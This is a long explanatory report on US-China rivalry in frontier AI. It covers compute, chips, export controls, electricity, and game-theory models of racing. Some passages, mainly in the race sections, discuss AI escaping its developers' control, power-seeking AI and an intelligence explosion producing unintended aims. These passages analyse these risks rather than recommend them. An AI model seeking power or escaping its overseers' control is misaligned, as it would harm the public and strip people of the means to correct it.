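# The United States, China and frontier AI: competition, the spread of models, deterrence and electricity

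## What the two countries are competing over, and with what

The United States and China are the two leading developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell the strongest publicly available models, and Chinese companies follow some months behind. Both governments treat the technology as a source of national power as well as income, and each worries about what the other could do with a lead. Much of the competition is over physical things such as chip factories and power stations. People who study it also borrow heavily from the language of the nuclear age, especially the terms deterrence and proliferation. Deterrence means keeping a rival from acting by making it expect that the act will fail or bring it more harm than benefit. Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to more states, groups or individuals.

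### Frontier models and what it takes to make one

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general ability at the time, so a model can stop being one within months as better models are released. It consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which a computer combines with an input, such as a question or a page of code, to produce an output. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the article *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* in the state-run Global Times (Chen and Gu, 2026).

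Training sets those numbers. The computer starts with random values, predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a text, measures the error, and shifts every parameter slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the computer adjusts the parameters to make rewarded outputs more likely. Running a model, which engineers call inference, computes answers without changing the parameters.

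Both kinds of work consume compute, the amount of calculation available to train or run AI models. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running at about two. Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text:

- Training: 6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations
- Running: 2 × 10^11 operations for each token

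An AI chip is a processor built for this sort of arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend. One chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 950 years to train the model, while 10,000 of them would need five weeks. Answering one question takes very little compute by comparison, but the total grows with the number of users. If 100 million people each use 10,000 tokens a day, running the model uses as much compute in two months as training it did. (Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the rule then applies to that fraction.) A country short of chips therefore has to choose between training its next model and running its current one.

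Chips need electricity, which is measured in two units that are often confused. A gigawatt (GW) measures power, the rate at which energy flows, and is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A terawatt-hour (TWh) measures energy. One gigawatt sustained for a year, or 8,760 hours, comes to 8.76 TWh. Data center builders care mostly about gigawatts, because chips need enough power at every moment, and a sufficient yearly average doesn't guarantee that.

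The remaining inputs are data and skilled people. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) attribute at least a decade of progress to deep learning, a method whose performance improves steadily with more data and computing power. Skilled people are still needed to choose the data, design the model and get thousands of chips to work as one machine.

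### Who leads in what

| Input | Leader at the end of 2026 | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Models | United States, by months | Chinese companies lead in models that anyone can download |
| Chip design | United States | Huawei is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia |
| Chip manufacturing | Neither: Taiwan | Factories in mainland China trail by years |
| Electricity | China | It generates more than twice as much as the United States |
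| Talent | No clear leader | China trains more engineers; American companies attract many of the best |

Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, as Rendall and colleagues point out. China claims the island, and a war or blockade there could cut the supply to everyone.

Talent is the area where it is hardest to judge which country leads. Many researchers in American laboratories grew up and first studied in China, so they count for China if researchers are counted by where they trained and for the United States if they are counted by where they work. A change in visa policy could also shift the totals without changing anyone's skills.

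The rows also differ in how quickly a country can change them. A company can release a better model in a few months, but a power plant or a chip factory takes years to build. A chip factory also needs machines that very few firms in the world can make. American rules on selling chips and chipmaking machines to China target these slow-changing inputs.

The models row splits in two because of open weights. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Kimi K3, for example, takes up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter, which fits on a hard drive sold in ordinary shops, though running it takes a rack of expensive chips. Once the parameters are published, the developer cannot recall them. Companies that keep their parameters private can still lose some of their advantage through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually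 stronger, model.

### What each government says it wants

*America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the US administration's policy website, opens with "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." According to the site, whoever builds the largest "SI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits.

When the White House refers to a "race for Super Intelligence", it means a race for AI in general, including the chatbots and coding tools already on sale. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records that President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) adds that the order gave regulators 60 days to write a definition. Written as one word, superintelligence keeps its narrower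 meaning from the older literature: AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks, perhaps as far ahead of us, in Rendall and colleagues' comparison, as we are of frogs or fieldmice.

Two earlier orders show that the aim predates its name. In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, December 2025), the president tied AI leadership to national and economic security and to "dominance across many domains". A cybersecurity order published in June (Federal Register, 2026) refers to "our global AI dominance" and to protecting American intellectual property from adversaries. These statements commit Washington to staying ahead in AI, but not to building a machine that outthinks everyone.

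Beijing's fullest current statement is its plan for the economy from 2026 to 2030, which the legislature passed in March 2026. In EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation, the planners undertake to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications". Most of what they write about AI concerns putting it to use, under the label "AI+", in factories, farms, clinics, schools and government offices. They treat the inputs in turn as well:

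- For chips, they want high-performance AI processors and an "independent, controllable" stock of hardware and software.
- For computing, they order feasibility studies of "ultra-large-scale" clusters, with clean electricity and data centers planned together.
- For talent, they promise university courses in AI and integrated circuits, and an immigration system for technical specialists.

One clause of the plan mentions "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", in a list with robots and multimodal models. "General AI" is presumably a translation of the usual Chinese phrase for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent humans at most mental tasks. In *China's Next Technology Push*, analysts at the German Marshall Fund, an American policy institute, also read the plan as putting broad deployment ahead of an exclusive focus on the frontier.

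China's five-year plan is ambitious. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlights its promise of "extraordinary measures" and quotes the researcher Meicen Sun on how the mood has changed since five years earlier, when Chinese policymakers mostly hoped not to fall too far behind the United States. DigiChina's *Forum* notes that the plan is also the first since Washington and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips, which helps explain why it emphasizes self-reliance throughout. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, warns that embracing AI everywhere does not guarantee success.

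Chinese officials talk less about winning when they address other countries. In October 2026 a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, invited more countries to join the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China promotes, and spoke of AI "for good and for all", according to the People's Daily Online report *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026). At home, China's planners wrote more bluntly of securing "strategic initiative in fierce international competition". Official documents are weak evidence of what a government will do and are very unlikely to reveal a secret program, but they are better evidence of where public money and officials' attention will go.

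### Three prizes

Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The United States and China are competing over at least three different things, and a policy that helps with one can hurt with another.

Countries gain economically from AI by using it and selling it widely. Both can benefit, since a Chinese factory can use AI to cut its costs without making an American hospital worse at reading scans. Being first helps a country set standards and win customers, but a country some months behind can still get most of the benefit. The size of that benefit is uncertain. In a 2023 survey of AI experts cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half the respondents saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Sceptics answer that procurement and production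 slow down even brilliant ideas. According to a summary by ChinaTechNews, the Chinese scholar Jiang Yuhao finds that the gains so far have gone mainly to data center operators and software developers, while productivity in other industries stagnates.

Military advantage is relative, so in this area one country's gain is the other's loss. A better tool for breaking into networks, for example, is useful only while the other side's defenses are worse. Gaining a military advantage from AI does not require superintelligence or even AGI, and most scholarship on AI and war deals with systems built for one narrow job. The advantage is also hard to measure. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

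The prize that frightens people is being first to superintelligence, because a small lead could grow quickly. AI systems already write much of the code that goes into new AI systems. If they take over the research as well, each generation could build the next one faster, which is known as an intelligence explosion. If one country is six months ahead and AI abilities double once a year, its systems are about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If the doubling time shrinks to one month, the same lead makes them 64 times as capable. These figures are invented, and nobody knows whether ability would translate into power in this way, but they show how a gap that hardly matters in trade might become a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China took the idea seriously enough to recommend a program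 modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

There are serious doubts about every step. Rendall and colleagues report political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence, in which case the loser of the race could still retaliate. Others expect spies to steal the winning methods before they could be decisive. The winner may also be unable to control what it has built, and would then gain nothing. The timing is just as uncertain. The 2,778 experts in the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and the estimated date has quickly moved earlier since then.

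The distinction matters for chip sales. If the goal is economic, the American government should want the world to run on American chips. Its official policy is to export the full range of American technology to allies and partners, and it has even let Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But those shipments shorten the American lead if the goal is to reach superintelligence first. A government that has not decided between these goals will tend to both promote and restrict chip exports.

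### How the parts connect

Chips and electricity determine how much AI a country can build and run. How long it stays ahead also depends on how quickly its advances spread through published weights, distillation, theft and people changing jobs. If they spread within months, the rival can safely wait and copy. Waiting becomes dangerous if one side can keep its lead, and especially if it can use that lead to get further ahead, so the rival has reason to consider stopping the project while it still can. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the idea, based on this reasoning, that states will deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

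The same fear can also lead governments to negotiate. In the weeks before the September 2026 summit, Chinese state media and commentators maintained that Washington had asked for talks on AI because it was afraid of losing its lead (Asia Times, 2026). They also expected tighter American controls, which in their view would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. That account flatters Beijing, but the summit did produce an agreement to hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some have likened the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Neither side had made clear what sort of incident would justify using it.

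## Why rivalry can become a race, and whether it has

### The security dilemma

Each government's fear of falling behind can intensify the other's, even if neither wants a war. Suppose China builds a cluster of 100,000 AI chips to run software for its factories and hospitals. American analysts can find the buildings on satellite images, but they cannot see whether the chips are being used to read X-rays or to find weaknesses in American networks. A cautious American official assumes the worse and asks for a larger American cluster or tighter limits on chip sales to China. Officials in Beijing then see the United States building up its own strength while restricting China's, and they respond in turn. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe and provoke a response.

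Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" that has already begun. Its analysts expect Beijing to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait, as Washington takes harsher measures to slow Chinese AI.

A security dilemma can go on for decades as a steady and expensive rivalry. It becomes a race when both sides believe there is a finishing line. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) define racing strictly, as making decisions about frontier AI that aim above all at reaching AGI before anyone else. They point out that countries don't race for GDP because no level of GDP counts as winning, whereas a decisive strategic advantage would.

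### How competition wears away caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of a race to build AI between teams, which could be companies or countries. Each team has some ability to build AI, a random number between 0 and μ. It then chooses a level of caution, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its ability minus its caution, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works as intended with probability s, where s is the winner's level of caution, and otherwise causes a disaster.

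A team with ability 1.4 that picks a caution of 0.9 scores 0.5. A less able rival, at 1.1, can beat it by picking a caution of 0.5, for a score of 0.6, and the world then faces an even chance of disaster. The number μ determines how much cutting corners helps. When μ is large, differences in ability usually outweigh anything a team could gain by being careless, but when μ is close to 0, ability hardly matters and the teams drop all precautions.

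The teams also differ in how much they mind losing. A working AI of its own is worth 1 to a team, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's working AI is worth 1 − e, where e measures enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team gains by changing only its own. When none of the n teams knows any team's ability, including its own, a team that cuts its caution s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. The same cut adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

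If all the teams know each other's ability, only the gap between the top two matters. With full enmity, a leader who is 0.3 ahead can set its caution no higher than 0.3, because above that level the runner-up could overtake by being more reckless, and would want to. The leader therefore wins, but with a 70% risk of disaster.

The formulas give these chances of disaster for a few cases:

| Case | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own ability | All abilities are public |
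|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Same, but half the enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Same as the first, but ability matters less (μ = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Same as the first, but five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity and more teams usually raise the risk. However, if each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a lot, extra teams can lower the risk slightly, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. Surprisingly, in every row the teams are safest when they know nothing, because a team that learns it is behind, or only just ahead, has a reason to gamble.

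That seems to conflict with arms control, which needs each side to check on the other. Part of the answer is that knowing who is ahead differs from knowing whether a rival is keeping a promise. The model contains no promises, and every team in it has to build the AI. Newer models let the players slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes one, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms share the danger of a disaster. The firms race forever if the risk is low and never race if it is high. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, so secrecy does harm once the firms have an understanding to protect.

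### When waiting can be the better choice

A two-country game with invented numbers shows how much the decision to race depends on the fear of losing control. Countries A and B each choose whether to race to superintelligence or to wait, which means using ordinary AI and not building superintelligence until somebody knows how to control it. For A, winning safely is worth 100 and B winning safely is worth 0. If both wait, A gets 60. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

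In one version, a winner that rushed always keeps control of its AI. In the other, it loses control 30% of the time, and both countries then lose 100.

| Choices | A's payoff, no risk of losing control | A's payoff, 30% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 60 | 60 |
| A races, B waits | 100 | 40 |
| A waits, B races | 0 | −30 |
| Both race | 50 | 5 |

If each side fears only losing, the two face a prisoner's dilemma. Side A should race whatever side B does, because racing gets it 100 rather than 60 if B waits, and 50 rather than 0 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 50, although both would have preferred the 60 they would get if both waited.

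With the 30% risk, racing alone is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40 to A, less than the 60 it gets if both wait. So if B waits, A now does better by waiting too. But if B races, A still does better by racing (5 against −30). The game has two stable outcomes, both waiting or both racing, and which one the countries reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or trust dilemma.

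In this example, A should wait if it thinks B is at least 64% likely to wait. If the risk of losing control is 50% instead, the threshold falls to 29%. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) similarly argues that the more dangerous both sides think a race would be, the less perfect a treaty's inspections have to be.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) built a fuller version in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* A racing state in their model runs a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. They vary how bad the catastrophe is, how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains and how uncertain the technology is. At one extreme, the perceived cost is so high that both states pause without needing to trust each other. At the other, both race even though they expect it to end badly, which is most likely when they are nearly level. Between these extremes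 are the trust dilemma and a lopsided case in which the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it. American opponents of a pause have this lopsided case in mind. Roussel and colleagues accept that the room for a stable pause looks small at present, but they think it is growing.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) concludes that AI rivalry between countries is a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Any country that pauses alone loses on that measure, so caution falls to the lowest level that still works. This result follows almost directly from the formula, which has no term for a disaster that strikes both countries. The paper's justification is that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and misaligned AI is a future one. This is an assumption about how governments think, though it may well be accurate.

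We cannot learn the real payoffs from any of these models, but we can use them to see where people disagree. Two advisers can both reason perfectly and still give a president opposite advice if one puts the risk of losing control at 2% and the other at 30%. Leaders also act on what they believe the risk to be, whatever it turns out to be.

### The case for racing, and the replies

The best-known case for racing comes from *Situational Awareness*, an essay series published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expected superintelligence to give those who have it "complete dominance over those who don't", and argued that the survival of the free world depended on getting there before China. He also argued that a comfortable lead would improve safety, because the United States could use some of that time for extra precautions at the most dangerous moment, and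 then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength.

That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made its call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first.

Racing China to build frontier AI is a good strategy for the United States only if a decisive advantage is possible, China is trying to gain one, the United States can keep a lead, and the winner keeps control of what it builds.

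**A decisive advantage is possible.** Katzke and Futerman grant this for the sake of argument, but say that AI would have to improve in a sudden leap, since rivals could otherwise keep up, and would have to cancel the other side's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being one step ahead would be enough. If we number the levels of AI ability, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. They also cite research on earlier general-purpose technologies which suggests that military strength depends heavily on having large numbers of weapons, which factories take time to make. A supporter of racing can answer that an intelligence explosion would turn a one-level lead into a fifteen-level lead before anyone built a factory. Nobody can rule this out, but such an explosion would make the last premise, about control, much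 harder to defend.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of why it matters whether a state believes its rival is trying to build superintelligence. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance that its own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. If the American state considers being at China's mercy as bad as extinction, building is the smaller risk. If China's chance were 5%, waiting would be the smaller risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that this probability isn't fixed, because an American crash program would give Beijing a reason to start its own. A mistaken belief in a race could therefore start one. They decline to say what a country should do in the hardest case, where it is certain that its rival would race no matter what.

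**A lead may be hard to keep.** Copying is cheaper than inventing, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at about level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of computer security, where level 5 means being able to hold off the best-resourced state attackers. They doubt that a few months of quick fixes could raise the companies to level 4 or 5, but concede that AI may come to favor defenders and make theft much harder.

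Katzke and Futerman argue that keeping the project's secrets could provoke an attack on it. China can keep pace if it can steal the work, but if it can't, and believes it is about to lose for good, it has a motive to attack first. China would hold back if it thought it had a decent chance of winning, but that means a close race, without the comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner wanted to use for safety. I find this the most damaging of the replies because it relies only on assumptions that the argument for racing already requires.

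**The winner keeps control.** Katzke and Futerman again argue from the premises for racing. An AI that could overwhelm a great power's armed forces could also overwhelm those of the country that built it if it escaped control. A decisive advantage also requires a sudden leap, which would leave the least time to check whether existing safeguards still worked. Rendall and colleagues report that 40% of researchers in the 2023 survey of AI experts saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

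Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need powerful models to study and to assist their work, so slowing development would also slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept part of this, but argue that if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before a more dangerous one replaces it. Much safety research also consists of tests that tell a developer when to stop, which are of little use to a developer that would lose too much by stopping. Several of the dangers also call for laws, treaties and institutions, and faster model development doesn't make these develop faster.

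A country that won the race and kept control of its AI might still lose its form of government. Whoever commanded the system, whether a company, an agency or a president, would have the same decisive advantage over fellow citizens as over foreigners. Katzke and Futerman direct this argument at Americans who want to race in order to protect democracy. It is less persuasive for China's leaders, because power there is already concentrated, although they would also have to worry about who controlled the system.

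In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) list seven things an American national project would have to get right, including keeping its lead, avoiding war, keeping control and preventing a seizure of power at home. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI development, so they are not neutral. Still, a project that must meet many conditions can be likely to fail even if it is likely to meet each one. If each of the seven had an independent 80% chance of going well, all seven would go well about 21% of the time.

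These replies show that racing is far more dangerous than its advocates allow, but not quite that restraint would work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate their argument with a payoff table that starts as a prisoner's dilemma. They first lower the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1, then the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. Racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. The table becomes a trust dilemma only when they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, arguing that cooperation is feasible and brings benefits of its own. They warn that only the order of the numbers matters, but this last step changes the order. A reader who thinks that no agreement with the other government would hold has no reason to accept the higher payoff.

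### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, think China does not yet appear to be racing. Beijing's five-year plan is mostly about using AI throughout the economy, and only one clause mentions "general AI". Neither country shows the secrecy and tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted in 2025 that governments invested relatively little in the most advanced systems, that researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and that developers had published the weights of many frontier models. A government that believed the first superintelligence would rule the world would be unlikely to let its companies publish their best models.

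Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, goes further, concluding in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Rendall and colleagues quote, that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A later paper with three co-authors traces how American technology companies spread this story. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on that paper, the industry's biggest firms have promoted it in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen used it in an essay against safety regulation. The story benefits companies that want less regulation and more public money.

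They could still be right. Knowing who promotes a claim tells us how skeptical to be, but whether the claim is true depends on what is happening in China. The best evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh comes from Chinese companies. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence, with investments of more than $53 billion. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, seized on this as proof that an American pause would give China the advantage.

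By late 2026 other Chinese companies were speaking openly about AI that improves itself. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Zhipu, a Beijing model developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. That distinction may not last, because if self-improvement works as some people expect, a company trying only to build a cheaper coding assistant could start a process that leads to superintelligence.

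Alibaba's announcement shows what one company hopes to build and how much it is prepared to spend, but it does not show that the Chinese state has a superintelligence program. The data centers Alibaba pays for can serve shoppers and office workers just as well. The five-year plan is also inconclusive, since the very large computing clusters that planners want studied would suit a superintelligence project or a big cloud business equally well. Beijing could have a secret program, though Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could hide one for long, at least while training takes enormous data centers.

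The Communist Party has begun to discuss superintelligence in its own press. In January 2026 the *People's Daily* ran a dialogue on why the subject was drawing the world's attention, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 2026). One of the two speakers, Zeng Yi, heads a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance. On 16 November, three days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen, the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") published an essay with a much starker warning that an intelligence explosion might leave AI with aims nobody intended and endanger humanity's existence. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who follows Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, judged that no Chinese publication of such standing had warned of existential risk so strongly before.

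The essay may be less significant than it seems. Some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) loosely to mean a burst of progress. Others treat the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, according to jacquesthibs, who also notes that the essay does not call for slowing down.

If China's leaders share the essay's fear, they have moved towards the version of the game in which waiting can be stable, and Washington would have a partner with a selfish reason to keep an agreement. But their belief in an intelligence explosion could also make conflict more likely. Rendall and colleagues had suggested that policymakers might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and so see little reason to fight over it. Leaders who believe in an intelligence explosion would not dismiss it, and they have grounds to fear an American lead as well as a loss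 of control.

On the public evidence, China is competing hard in AI as a whole, and some of its companies want to build superintelligence, but its government is probably not running a crash program to build it first. The American government talks about a race much more, yet it has let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China, which would be an odd choice if it thought the race was nearly over. By the strict definition neither state is racing, though their companies come closer to it. I would change my mind about China's government if the country's leading laboratories stopped publishing weights and letting researchers travel, while state money moved into one or two closed projects.

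## How American chip controls work and how China responds

Even AI chips made in Taiwan depend on American designs and technology, so the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can restrict who gets them. The bureau has restricted sales to China since October 2022, though it has changed how strict the limits are several times. In parts of 2026, the Chinese government did more than the US government to keep American chips out of China.

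### From a threshold to a shipment

To define which chips it controls, the bureau uses a score called total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

A data center chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a license for export to China. A lower-scoring chip can also need one if it has high performance per square millimeter of silicon. Otherwise Nvidia could avoid the license requirement by dividing the same computing power among more, smaller chips.

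Suppose Tencent, a Chinese internet company, orders 1,000 H200s. Nvidia applies for a license, and officials from several departments review the buyer, its owners and its plans for the chips. They can approve the sale, approve it with conditions or refuse it. For some goods, they must refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve, which lawyers call a presumption of denial.

Tencent's chips would come from Taiwan, but American law would still cover them. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over goods made abroad if the manufacturer used certain American technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security also keeps the Entity List, a blacklist of companies that nobody may supply with controlled goods without a license.

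China could avoid these controls by making equally good chips itself, so the bureau also controls chipmaking machines. Lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon, are the hardest to replace. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and it has never shipped one to China. Chinese factories use older machines with 193-nanometer light and print the finest patterns in several passes, which is slower and spoils more chips.

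High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is another choke point. Its memory chips are stacked in layers next to the processor so that data can move between them quickly. At one byte each, the 100 billion parameters of the invented model fill 100 gigabytes, and the chip has to read all of them to produce one token. An H200 reads 4.8 terabytes a second, so in the simplest setup a single user gets at most 48 tokens a second, however fast the chip can calculate. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, make nearly all of the world's HBM.

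### Four years of changing rules

The first rule, issued on October 7, 2022, covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Among chips, it applied only to those that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections between its chips and kept selling them to China. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the connection test and added the one for performance per square millimeter. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just under the relevant limit of 2,400. It was poor at training models but good at running them, because its memory was nearly as fast as the H200's.

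In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more chipmaking machines to the controls in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024). The Biden administration's last and most ambitious attempt was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It would have sorted countries into roughly three groups, with license requirements and volume caps for most of them, according to Export Compliance Daily. It would also have controlled the parameters of the most advanced closed models. American companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

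That decision left companies unsure which of the older requirements restated in the Diffusion Rule still applied, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. One of these requirements covered chips sold to Chinese companies' branches outside China. On May 31, 2026, the bureau issued guidance that such sales needed a license and had needed one since 2023, Tolomia (2026) reported. It is unclear how many chips the branches had bought in the meantime, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, and the guidance let them keep using the chips they had.

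Policy on direct sales to China changed even more. In April 2025 the Trump administration required licenses for the H20. By August it had agreed to grant them in return for 15% of the revenue, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. On December 8, 2025 the president announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which has more than six times the H20's score.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the announcement into a rule. Officials now consider each application for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. A seller's shipments to China may not exceed half of its sales to American customers. The chips must also go to the United States for testing and would presumably incur a 25% tariff there, according to *US Commerce Department Revises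 License Review Policy* (2026).

Very few of the approved chips reached China at first. The bureau approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, but the records are marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). Deliveries were still negligible in July (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026). In August, Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent import some chips. The United States allowed each company up to 100,000, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). For most of the chips, that meant Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them.

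Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped selling them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why or say whether sales would resume, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 each, Nvidia sold about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved.

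This was the position in early December 2026:

| What a Chinese company might want | American law | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Chips below the thresholds | Usually no license | Too weak to be much use for frontier training |
| H200 and similar chips | License possible, with conditions | Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Nvidia's newer and stronger chips | License needed, refusal presumed | No legal sales |
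| HBM sold separately, machines for advanced chips | License needed, refusal usual | Old stocks and Chinese substitutes |
| Large amounts of rented compute outside the United States | License needed since November 19 | Existing suppliers have until February to get one |

### The November 2026 rule on renting

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent remote access to advanced chips they were not allowed to buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security had decided in 2009 that selling computing over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Computing power rented abroad makes up about 23% of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32% in 2027, according to Institute for Progress estimates cited in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026).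 About two-thirds of the rental demand goes to Southeast Asia, so data centers there may supply about 15% of the computing power China uses.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued on November 16, closes most of this route. It has four parts:

- **Renting.** Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data center outside the United States needs a license if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP of compute to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A data center that takes on such customers later needs a license too.
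- **Five countries.** Advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil need a license whoever the customer is, because the bureau sees a high risk that they will end up elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files regular reports.
- **Chip factories.** Designers in China, and in other places that need a license for AI chips, have fewer ways to show a factory such as TSMC, the largest Taiwanese chipmaker, that their designs fall outside the controls.
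- **The AI Diffusion Rule.** The bureau formally repeals it.

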